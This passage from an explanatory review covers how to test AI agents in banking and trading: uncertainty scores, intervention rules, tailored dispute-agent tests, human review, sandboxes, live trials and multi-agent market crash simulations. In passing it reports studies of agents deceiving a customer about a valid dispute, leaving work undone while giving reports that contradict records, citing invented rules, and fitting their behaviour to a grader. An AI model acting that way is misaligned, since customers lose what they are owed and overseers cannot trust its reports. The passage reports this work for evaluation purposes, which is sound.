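For example, suppose an agent with a confidence of −20 reads a response from a peer with a confidence of −10, then writes a new response with a confidence of −12. The trust weight is 0.62 and the agent's updated confidence is −15.0. If the peer's confidence were −40, the trust weight would be only 0.27 and the updated confidence would be −17.8, because the method gives less weight to a revision based on a less confident peer. The system's uncertainty is the average confidence over all responses, with the sign reversed.

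Li and colleagues tested UMAS with two models, two ways of organising the agents and five benchmarks, using 200 questions from each.

| Average AUROC (%) | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best method using only the final output | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Average over the whole graph, without trust weights | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| UMAS | 74.9 | 74.0 |

Most of the improvement came from averaging over all the responses, and the trust weights added less. The calculation adds almost no time. In one test, a debate took 84 seconds per question and UMAS added 0.14 milliseconds, while methods that needed repeated samples took 127 seconds. The score can also help choose between answers. In four tests with GPT-4o mini, picking the least uncertain of five complete runs raised accuracy by 5.5 to 12.6 points, though a user then has to pay for five runs.

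UMAS works only with models that provide token probabilities, and it assumes that the agents cooperate. It also can't detect an error that all the agents make with high confidence. A low score therefore offers little protection against false consensus, and a bank would still need to check the answer against an outside source, such as the original bond contract.

### When a warning is worth acting on

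The right response to uncertainty depends on its source. An agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous and check a second source when a tool is unreliable. It should hand the case to a person who is likely to do better, or stop if continuing could cause irreversible damage. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a robot planner that uses conformal prediction to list the plausible next actions. It proceeds if there is only one and asks for help if there are several.

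The probability of failure isn't enough to decide whether to step in. Two trading agents may each have a 30% chance of failing, but one has only drafted an order and the other has already sold the bonds. Cancelling the draft could prevent a loss, while a warning about the completed sale may be useless. The relevant quantity is the intervention advantage:

advantage = expected result of intervening now − expected result of continuing

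An intervention is worthwhile when this advantage exceeds its cost, and timing matters a great deal. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B made its first wrong move about a third of the way through a run on average, and Llama about a fifth of the way through. Both models reported around 85% confidence in that move. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama, largely because the agents had used up too many of their steps.

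Intervening early can disrupt a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a rule for when to intervene. If an intervention rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d).

If an intervention rescues 30% of failing runs (r) and spoils 10% of successful ones (d), it does more good than harm only when the agent fails more than 25% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, with an agent that fails 10% of the time, the intervention would rescue 30 of the 100 failures but spoil 90 of the 900 successes. With an agent that fails 40% of the time, it would rescue 120 tasks and spoil 60. Most of the harm to otherwise successful runs came from interventions in the first two steps, so a bank has to weigh the risk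 of acting too late against the risk of interrupting good work.

These rates also differ between tasks. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) tested interventions with four models on nine benchmarks and found that the same feedback could repair failures on one benchmark but none on another. Feedback worked mainly when the failure left a visible sign, such as an error message.

*Accurate Failure Prediction* recommends comparing results with and without the intervention on a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. That is enough to reveal a large effect but not to estimate a recovery rate precisely. If an agent fails 10 of 100 pilot tasks and the intervention rescues three of those, the estimated recovery rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

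## How is a test fitted to the setting where a system will be used?

A pilot of 50 to 100 tasks is of little use to a bank unless the tasks resemble the agent's future work. To fit a test to its setting, the tester starts with the job and works back to the questions:

1. Describe what the system will do and whom its mistakes affect.
2. List the losses that matter.
3. Choose a measure and a pass threshold for each loss.
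4. Build the cases from real work.
5. Include the people and software that will surround the model.
6. Compare the results with the present way of doing the job.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) has a similar checklist for organisations. It recommends testing complete workflows in an environment as close to production as possible, and deciding beforehand which actions a person must review.

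### An agent for payment disputes

Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle disputes over card payments. A cardholder might report that a sofa never arrived. The agent checks the transaction, asks for evidence, then opens a claim, refuses to open one, or passes the case to staff. Its mistakes can also hurt people who never talk to it, such as the merchant who loses the payment or the employee who has to correct the error.

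Earlier tests of agents are a good source for the list of losses. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives an example in which an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 told a customer that the bank couldn't dispute a $520 charge for an undelivered sofa, although the customer was entitled to a dispute. *FraudBench* (2026) covers the opposite danger, in which the caller is fraudulent and the agent may need to refuse or escalate. In public services, the main near-term risk according to *Read and Ignore* (2026) was omitted work and reports that contradicted the records, so staff have to notice for themselves that the work wasn't done.

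The bank could turn such losses into a table like this one. The thresholds are examples, since each bank would set its own based on its costs.

| Loss | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent turns away a customer with a valid claim | Share of valid disputes that it refuses or never opens | No higher than for staff |
| The bank refunds a fraudster | Share of staged fraud calls that end in a refund | No higher than for staff |
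| The agent breaks a rule, for instance by issuing a refund without approval | Attempts at forbidden actions | None in 300 cases |
| The agent skips a required step | Share of cases with the right outcome, no forbidden action and every required step | At least 95% |
| Identical cases end differently | Share of cases that succeed in all three runs | At least 90% |
| Staff spend their time on corrections | Minutes of staff time per case | Fewer than today |

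If an agent takes no forbidden action in 300 test cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate at about 1%. If that is too high, code outside the model should block the action. The agent has to meet every threshold, because shorter calls don't make up for payments to fraudsters. The bank should set the thresholds before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that its preferred agent already meets.

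Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, tested an agent of this kind at the Bank of Montreal. Their test, Smart Dispute, has 50 synthetic cases based on the bank's policy. A simulated customer describes the problem, and the agent uses business tools to make the required checks and act on them. The researchers compared two versions built on the same models. In one, a single agent received the whole policy and decided what to do next. In the other, ordinary program code moved the model through a graph of 26 steps and gave it only the part of the policy relevant to each step.

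With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of the 50 cases that succeeded in all three runs rose from 54% to 96% (Wilson interval 87% to 99%). The bank should therefore test the model together with its final software.

"Success" here meant the right outcome with no forbidden action. Luo and colleagues also checked whether the agent had completed every required step. On the longest procedures, the single-agent version achieved a safe outcome in 72% to 77% of runs but never completed all the steps. The table has a separate row for missing steps because a skipped identity check, for example, may do no harm until a fraudster calls.

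### How much human review?

The dispute agent will rarely work alone. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat the agent and its human reviewers as one system and look for the cheapest review rule that is reliable enough:

minimise cost(rule), subject to reliability(rule) ≥ target

A rule might be a confidence threshold, like the one for loan applications. The tester chooses the rule using one set of cases, then checks it on a separate set without changing it.

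The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tried this with 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, in which an agent answers a question about a patient's record. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. At those rates, a bank with 10,000 disputes a month would have to review 960 more of them each month with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 probably needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. A bank would probably want a target well above 76%, and would have to pay for more review to reach it.

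### Cases from real work

A random sample of last year's disputes shows how the agent would do on a normal day, but it may contain hardly any fraud. The bank can add fraud cases if it reports them separately. Suppose fraud makes up half of the test but only 1% of real disputes, and the agent handles 98% of ordinary cases and 60% of fraud cases correctly. Its raw score is 79% and its expected score in use is 97.6%, but the bank most needs to see the 60% score on fraud.

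Old files also need checking before they can serve as an answer key, because staff make mistakes. Even published tests contain errors. *J-tau* (2026) notes that τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, still includes unsolvable tasks after several revisions of its data.

The most common objection to tailored tests is their cost, because good cases take a lot of work. For CAIA, a benchmark of cryptocurrency analysis, Dai, Peng and colleagues started with more than 10,000 questions from over 3,000 users (*When Hallucination Costs Millions*, October 2025). Language models cut these to about 1,000, and 92 specialists then rated them, with at least four reviews per task. This left 178 tasks. The selection also changed the mix of questions, so a CAIA score does not estimate how often a model would satisfy those users.

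GPT-5, with access to 23 tools, answered 67.4% of the tasks correctly, while 16 entry-level analysts averaged 80%. But the analysts did only a tenth of the tasks, so each task counted for more than 5 percentage points of their score. GPT-5 has since had several successors, and the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Models made 55.5% of their tool calls to general web search even though specialised tools could supply the answers, and this finding may have stayed more relevant.

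### From written cases to live use

A bank can keep costs down by starting with cheap evidence and paying for more realistic tests only if the agent passes.

| Evidence | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written cases | Limited, because nobody reacts to the agent | Expert time at the start, little afterwards | High |
| Simulated users | Moderate, though often too cooperative | Low per conversation | Fairly high |
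| Sandbox where actions change records | Moderate to high | High to build, low to run | High |
| Shadow running beside staff | Real cases, but no reactions from customers | Staff time for comparing results | Partial, if the bank saves the cases |
| Limited live trial | High | High, and mistakes cause real losses | Low |
| Monitoring after release | Highest | Continuous | None, since each case occurs once |

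Simulated users tend to make an agent's job too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and gave the same roles to 31 language models. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and they were less polite and slower to supply details. In a small trial, GPT-5-mini resembled the people less overall when it was instructed to behave more like them. The participants were also playing a role, so real customers may differ even more from simulated ones.

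Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then testing with people on a smaller set of tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. In the dispute test, employees from another department could play the cardholders in 100 of the cases.

Grading needs the same kind of check. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes a τ-bench task only if the final database is identical to the expected one and its replies contain the required information. The people in Zhou's study considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and judged 33% of the passes to be failures or only partial successes. Customer satisfaction isn't a sufficient measure either, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the rules didn't allow.

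A sandbox is a copy of the working environment where an agent can change records without affecting real accounts. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built one for an invented bank with 698 policy and product documents. Its 97 tasks include disputed transactions and require about 19 documents on average. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent can't use them until it finds the right page. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when agents received the necessary documents directly, none exceeded 39.7%, so finding documents was only part of the difficulty.

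Results like these go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Qwen3.8 Max as the top scorer on the current version, τ³-Banking, at 51.3%. A bank that had ruled out agents because of the March figure would need to test again, which is much less work once the sandbox exists.

### An investor with a hidden strategy

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) combines a simulated user with the open web. A language model plays a user who has a trading strategy in mind and reveals each detail only when the agent raises it. The agent must find its own data, test the strategy on past markets without using information from after a cutoff date, and hand over the results. Programs recompute the returns, and an AI model grades the parts that need judgement. A session passes only if the user is satisfied and the work clears 15 critical checks.

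Four coding agents and one model without tools each attempted ten tasks three times, and none of the 150 sessions passed. The simulated user was satisfied in 35 sessions, but programs found a fault in all 35. In 29 of them, the agent delivered no trade log or no prices, so nobody could verify the returns it reported. The AI grader's checks alone would have passed 17 of the 35.

When nothing passes, the test itself may be at fault, so two finance experts reviewed 60 of the sessions. They attributed 53 failures to the agent, 3 to the simulated user and 4 to the grading. On 30 sessions, the AI grader's agreement with the experts was 0.87, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.93. The experts had not helped build FinCosmos, but they were paid members of the team. They also checked whether the simulated user kept to its hidden strategy and rules, but this doesn't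 show that real investors behave the same way.

The pass rule was also strict. No session passed, but two would have without two completeness checks that nearly every session failed. About 70% of the agents' turns hit a five-minute limit. The zero pass rate is therefore strong evidence that a satisfied user is a poor sign of sound work, but weaker evidence about what the agents could do with more time.

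Cao and colleagues then gave Claude Code a memory and let it practise with feedback after each session. It passed all ten tasks after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. Its notes came to include the files and tables that the grader required. Some of that is useful professional practice, but it is also how an agent learns to pass one particular test. Test content can also reach an agent more directly. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* reports that one agent's set-up contained examples from the test itself, and the leaderboard's results now use a different agent.

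The best defence against overfitting to the test is to keep the final cases secret and freeze the agent before it is tested on them. FinCosmos can also generate new tasks, since its six strategy components combine into about 3.8 million strategies. An agent that has learned to do the work should pass these new tasks as well.

### Payments as evidence

The Agent Money Benchmark, also from November 2026, checks payment records as well as answers. Agents buy data from simulated sellers with real digital dollars, and programs compare each payment with the seller's quote. Chen and colleagues ran 12 models on 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions that used live market data. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the 12 models did so in 52 of 108 cases.

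Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such payment requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid them all. Sonnet had passed every task about buying data within a budget, so a client who tested only that skill would have missed this weakness. Some of the charges were as small as a tenth of a cent, and each model tried each task only once. BlockRun, which developed the benchmark, also runs the gateway the agents used to reach the models, so it has a commercial interest in agents that pay for services.

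### Beside staff, then with real customers

In shadow running, the agent processes real disputes alongside the staff, but nobody acts on its output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk uses. According to *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), shadow running can expose missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. But customers never see the agent's replies, so shadow running can't show whether those replies would lead someone to drop a valid claim.

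The bank needs a live trial for that. It could send a small random share of disputes to the agent and agree beforehand on which results would stop the trial. Showing that the agent is no worse than staff takes many cases. If the agent and staff each wrongly reject 2% of 1,000 valid claims, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the agent's true error rate could still be 50% higher than the staff's.

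Random assignment matters when measuring a system's effect because some cases are easier than others. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries raised the success rate in contesting card disputes by 11.0 percentage points over a control group. The comparison was not randomised, so some of the gain may come from easier cases in the group that used the summaries.

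The evidence from debt collection is better. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers in a randomised experiment and found the AI substantially less effective at getting borrowers to repay. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap. Yet a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. A one-month trial could not have measured this lasting effect.

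In an earlier field experiment in the Netherlands, an algorithm that decided which debtors to call achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than human officers did (Zhou and Wang, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection*). AI was therefore better than people at choosing whom to call but worse at making the calls, so "AI for debt collection" would have been too broad a description of the use to test.

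### Trading agents with real money

DX Research Group ran the largest live trial of trading agents and reported it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 3,505 agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days. Users supplied the money and the instructions, but only the agents could place ordinary trades. Trading volume was about $20 million.

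The team found the five main faults in the agents' instructions before launch by replaying market situations and running test populations. In one test population, agents cited invented rules in 57% of their decisions to sell, and changes to the wording cut this to 3%. In another test, the team moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first. The share of agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The team found both problems without using real money.

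The live run added real users and a market that the agents themselves moved. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. They didn't communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that the others saw. An earlier simulation with play money had produced similar rushes, and the live trial showed that they also happen when losses are real. The trial also showed how much users' instructions vary. Users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who simply asked the agent to outperform. However, the instructions were not randomly assigned, and careful users may have differed in other ways.

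Barton and colleagues also report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled. That figure excludes orders the system rejected beforehand, and a trade can settle and still lose money. For a bank's trading agent, the settlement rate would belong in one row of the loss table, next to separate measures of losses and broken limits.

### Shared designs, private cases

Testing continues after the system passes a live trial, because model providers release new versions and the bank changes its own policies. The bank can rerun its saved cases after every update and have staff review a random sample of live disputes each week. If wrongful refusals rise above the threshold, the bank returns the work to staff until it finds the cause.

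Tailored tests remain hard to compare across firms. Nobody outside the Bank of Montreal can rerun Smart Dispute, because its policy and cases are private. Chatrath and colleagues partly address this by separating a shared procedure from each workflow's own cases and definition of success. Banks could agree on the losses, the measures and how to sample disputes while keeping their own cases secret. The secrecy would also make it harder for developers to train agents on the test.

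Scores from different banks would still depend on how hard their cases are. One way to correct for this is to run the same reference agent on every bank's cases. If bank A's agent scores 90% on cases where the reference agent scores 85%, and bank B's agent scores 80% on cases where the reference agent scores 60%, bank B may well have the better agent.

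## How is a stress test with many interacting agents built and checked?

Tests designed for one bank's work usually examine a single agent. A backtest, the usual test of a trading agent, does too. The agent trades on recorded prices, which its own orders don't change. This is a fair approximation for one small trader, but many agents trading the same share would change its price. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which tests trading agents on false news, notes this limit of its own backtest. An agent-based simulation can include the effect of agents' trades on prices, because its prices come from the orders of many simulated participants.

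Published trading agents have had little testing of this kind. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, selected 15 academic trading systems from 127 candidate papers and rated how well each design would cope with market stress and attacks. No design earned full credit on any of the four measures of robustness, and 12 earned no credit on at least one. Seven of the systems have released code, which produces trading decisions or runs backtests but cannot place orders. None of the seven releases enforces a loss or position limit outside the language model, and QuantAgent's release lacks the risk agent that its paper describes.

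A "no credit" rating means only that the paper does not describe a safeguard, and a firm using the design may have added one. The ratings also depend on judgement, since an AI model that assessed the same systems disagreed with the researchers on 53% of individual ratings.

### Turning orders into prices

The designer of a simulated market must first decide how orders change the price. Most real exchanges use an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy or sell. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes three actions a trader can take: place a limit order, which sets a price and waits in the book; place a market order, which trades immediately at the best prices available; or cancel a waiting order. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the earliest.

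Suppose a share trades at about $100 and an agent sends a market order to sell 600 shares.

| Price offered by buyers ($) | Shares wanted | Shares the agent sells |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99 | 200 | 200 |
| 99.98 | 300 | 300 |
| 99.90 | 500 | 100 |

The agent receives $99.97 per share on average, and the best remaining offer is $99.90. If the buyers at $99.90 had cancelled and the next offer had been $95, the last 100 shares would have sold for $95. Such cancellations can turn a fall into a crash. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), each simulated market maker (a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell) withdraws its offers once price swings exceed its own threshold. As the swings grow, more market makers leave, and sales of the same size push the price down further.

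A price-impact rule replaces the book with a formula. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this one:

new price = old price + constant × (units bought − units sold)/number of agents

With a constant of 10, the price rises by 10 × 40/100 = 4 if 100 agents together buy 40 more units than they sell. The constant is small for a deep market, where large orders hardly move the price, and large for a thin one.

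The formula is easy to check by hand, but its assumptions affect the results. Because it divides by the number of agents, 200 agents who buy 80 more units than they sell also move the price by 4. A simulation with this rule can show what happens when agents behave more alike, but adding more agents of the same kind does not make the price move further. Wang and Saxena's simulated market multiplies the constant by the number of shares without dividing by the number of agents, so each additional seller pushes the price down further.

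The rule also makes price changes proportional to order size. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), a proposal for simulating markets, reports that the impact of real orders grows roughly with order size raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.6. At a power of 0.5, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. A proportional rule fitted to ordinary orders may therefore exaggerate the effect of mass selling, unless buyers are also withdrawing. Under the rule, a price change also lasts until someone trades the other way, whereas in real markets part of it fades. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) describes formulas that include this fading, and detailed simulators such as ABIDES, which also model how orders match and how long messages take to arrive.

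### The agents and what they see

The agents can differ in their underlying model, instructions, starting portfolio, information and timing. Sharing any of these can make them act alike, so a tester who wants to study one has to vary the others. Ross and colleagues gave all their traders the same starting portfolio. The traders then ran out of cash or shares at similar moments and responded similarly, whichever model they used. A tester could mistake this for a similarity between the models.

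Each agent should see only what it would see in use. Traders in Ross's market see the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the asset's value. In Wang and Saxena's market, a news headline reaches each agent with probability 14/15, because 14 of the 15 designs they reviewed read news. Each agent there decides once every 240 seconds, an interval based on how long TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took to decide.

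Running hundreds of agents that each consult a language model is expensive, so Wang and Saxena measured the models' decisions in advance. They showed 108 market situations three times each to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and recorded how often each model bought, sold or held. The simulated agents then bought, sold or held with the recorded probabilities. As a check, the researchers ran ten markets in which Luna made live decisions for 200 agents after a false headline. Nine crashed, the same number as with the recorded probabilities.

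*Bridging Semantics and Utilities* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation differently. A language model reads the news once for each type of investor, and a formula turns that reading into separate orders for each agent. With 500 agents, this needed 119 times fewer model calls than consulting the model for every agent. But the method assumes that investors of the same type read the news in nearly the same way, so it can't measure how similar their readings are.

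### The shock, the measures and the baseline

Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100 and introduced a shock after ten minutes. They also ran each shock without AI agents, because the AI agents caused only the difference from that baseline.

| Shock | Deepest fall without AI agents (%) |
|---|---|
| False headline about an investigation | 0.1 |
| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6 |
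| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2 |

The baseline depends on assumptions, including that value traders together buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. The smaller sale adds 200 shares a second, so the price should stop falling at about 200/80 = $2.50 below its starting point, close to the simulated 2.6%. With half as many value traders, the larger sale lowered the price by 18.4% instead of 9.2%. Using such a test to predict the size of a crash therefore requires good evidence for the figure of 80 shares a second per dollar.

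The baseline in Ross's simulation is a market of noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Pricing an asset better than random traders is a weak test, so a bank would learn more from a second baseline with conventional trading programs, which its AI agents might replace.

A test also needs separate measures for the agents and for the market, because an agent that sells early in a crash may protect its own investor while deepening the fall for everyone else. For each agent, Wang and Saxena compared the investor's result with the result of simply holding the shares. For the market, they recorded the deepest fall and counted a drop of at least 5% as a flash crash.

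### How many runs?

The same simulated market can end very differently each time it runs. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put six different language models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random numbers. They found a price bubble in 26 runs, counting as a bubble any price more than five times the asset's true value for at least three periods in a row.

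If a market has a 50% chance of forming a bubble, three runs will all have the same result a quarter of the time, and a researcher might conclude that the market always or never forms bubbles. Ross and colleagues used only three to five runs per condition, which can be enough to reveal a very large effect but not to estimate how often a market fails. Even with 50 runs, the margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 14 percentage points, and 50 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of about 6%.

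Adding agents or running the simulation longer doesn't solve this problem. A hundred agents trading for a hundred rounds make 10,000 decisions, but they affect one another, and the whole run gives only one observation of whether the market crashes.

Testing two settings under the same random conditions allows a more precise comparison without more runs. Wang and Saxena gave each pair of settings the same random price movements and the same shock, then repeated this with 50 sets of random numbers. Differences due to chance largely cancel out, as they do when two models answer the same exam questions.

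### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a market becomes less stable as more agents use the same model. It could simulate the market with 100 agents each time, building 20, 40, 60, 80 and then all 100 of them on model A and splitting the rest evenly among several other models. The agents' portfolios and instructions, the news and the timing would stay the same.

Ross and colleagues raised the share of AI traders from zero to 100% by replacing noise traders. This measures the effect of more AI in the market, not of more agents running on the same model.

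Even the bank's version can mislead if model A is quicker to sell than the others. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the largest shock from 9.2% to 17.3%, while an equal mix of three models deepened it to only 12.8%. The smaller increase may come from Luna's behaviour rather than from the diversity of models, because a third of the mixed agents used Luna, which doesn't sell merely because prices fall. The bank should therefore repeat the experiment with model B dominant, and again with model C dominant.

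Wang and Saxena also changed other settings one at a time. For runs with DeepSeek agents, the table gives the share that crashed after the false headline.

| Setting | 200 agents (%) | 400 agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93 | 100 |
| Twice as many value traders | 0 | 100 |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0 | 100 |
| Five investor personalities | 4 | 100 |
| Each agent decides every 60 to 600 seconds | 0 | 13 |

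All four changes prevented most or all crashes with 200 agents, but only varied timing still made much difference with 400, so the number of agents needed for a crash depends on the set-up. Changing one setting at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. For example, a shared model might be harmless in a deep market but dangerous in a thin one. Testers should therefore also vary the most important settings together.

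### Choosing the scenarios

Historical replay tests models on events that really happened. Wang and Saxena used four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a fake press release in 2000 that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. A replayed scenario is known to be possible, but the next crisis may look quite different.

Experts can design shocks that have not happened yet. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) tested the reserves behind a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed price. The shocks included a 10% fall in the value of the reserves and a coordinated rush to cash in coins, across 1,200 randomised scenarios. To make so many runs practical, the study used scripted agents and tried language models only as a proof of concept.

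Testers can also vary a shock's strength. For *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) of Santander's AI laboratory wrote 50 requests to assess a bank's risks, then made ten harder versions of each by adding different amounts of contradictory, excessive, ambiguous or outdated information. The average quality of the answers fell by 31.8% for a single agent and by 32.6% to 35.4% for four kinds of agent team. The single agent served as a baseline for checking whether teamwork offered any protection, and apparently it did not.

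People tend to write dramatic scenarios and may overlook a series of small problems. Automated search looks for the most probable series of events that ends in failure. Aviation researchers developed one form of it, adaptive stress testing, to find near-collisions in simulated air traffic. The search program chooses disturbances, observes the result and tries to maximise

log P(event 1) + log P(event 2 | event 1) + log P(event 3 | events 1 and 2) + …

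among runs that end in failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a sudden 10% fall in prices would break the market and has a chance of one in 10,000. A moderate fall, a delayed price feed and the withdrawal of one market maker might break it too. If each of these has a one-in-ten chance given what came before, the sequence has a chance of one in 1,000, so it is ten times as likely as the dramatic shock. The result is only as good as the assumed probabilities. A search program also readily exploits mistakes in the simulator, so a person has to check that the path it finds could happen in a real market. A bank could run the search with cheap scripted agents and then repeat the worst cases with real models.

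A reverse stress test works backwards from the failure. With the price-impact rule above, a constant of 10 and 100 agents, suppose the failure is a price drop of 20 in one round:

units sold in excess of purchases = 20 × 100/10 = 200

If no agent can sell more than four units per round, at least 50 agents have to sell in the same round. The bank looks for anything that could make half of the agents do this, such as a shared news feed, a faulty model update or identical loss limits. If the bank finds a plausible cause, it can change the design before estimating how likely that cause is.

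Wang and Saxena did something close to this by raising the number of agents until a false headline caused a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to trade the same share and follow the same model's decisions to have the same effect.

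### Does the simulation resemble a market?

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, asks for testbeds that are externally valid, meaning that researchers can say under which real conditions their conclusions should and should not be trusted. Researchers most often check financial simulations by comparing them with the known statistical features of markets. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues list three: extreme price changes are far more frequent than a bell curve predicts, turbulent periods cluster, and past returns are little help in predicting the next one.

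A simulation that lacks these features is probably wrong, but having them is only weak evidence that its agents are realistic. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment with simple traders fitted to the decisions of language models. The simulated market produced almost no excess of extreme price changes when the traders interacted moderately, but many extreme changes when the same traders interacted more strongly. A researcher could therefore match this feature of real markets by adjusting the market mechanism, even if the traders were unrealistic.

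A match is more convincing when older models failed to achieve it. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), adding language-model traders kept the usual statistical features and reproduced a less familiar pattern that conventional simulated traders had missed, in which shares close to their all-time high tend to have lower returns afterwards. Setting numerical targets in advance also helps. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* proposes at least 50 simulated sessions and a target range for each feature, but nobody has tested this yet. Most of these features describe ordinary trading, so even a good match does not show how the simulated agents would behave in a panic.

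### Do language models trade like people?

Experiments with human traders offer a more direct comparison. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory market in which people reliably produce bubbles. Participants trade an asset for 30 periods, and its true value is always 14 units. The researchers ran 19 markets with people and others with 20 copies of a single language model. The average human price was typically about 21 units from the true value, compared with about 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, and less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models produced small bubbles, but the researchers concluded that language models should not stand in for people in such markets.

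Newer models differ even more. Saxena and colleagues repeated another classic experiment, in which six participants forecast a price for 50 periods and higher forecasts push the price up. Five of the 15 models they tested formed bubbles.

| Traders | Average overpricing (%) | Runs with a bubble (%) | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 240 | 83 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
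| Qwen3-14B | 325 | 100 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 142 | 100 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Qwen3-14B came closest to people overall, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as people's and took more than twice as long to deflate. A regulator who used it to decide how quickly to halt trading would be working with the wrong timing. Models can also exaggerate human habits, such as expecting a trend to continue. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the strength of this expectation as 0.60 for people and 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini in a trend-following role.

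These differences matter if the simulated traders represent human investors, because they should then behave like people. If they represent other banks' AI agents, they should be compared with those agents instead and don't need to behave like people.

### Prompts, versions and memory

Changes in wording affect simulated traders too. In a pilot study by Wang, Cao and colleagues, 44% of paraphrases changed the agent's trades by more than its normal random variation. The researchers also varied the investor's described attitude to risk in steps, and in a third of the comparisons between neighbouring levels, the trades moved in the wrong direction. A tester should therefore write several versions of each instruction and treat the differences in results as part of the margin of error.

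Results also depend on the model's settings and version. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when Saxena and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode. In Wang and Saxena's review, 12 of the 15 papers used models from the GPT-4 family, but the current TradingAgents code uses GPT-6 Sol by default. Published results for the older models may be weak evidence about the agents people run today.

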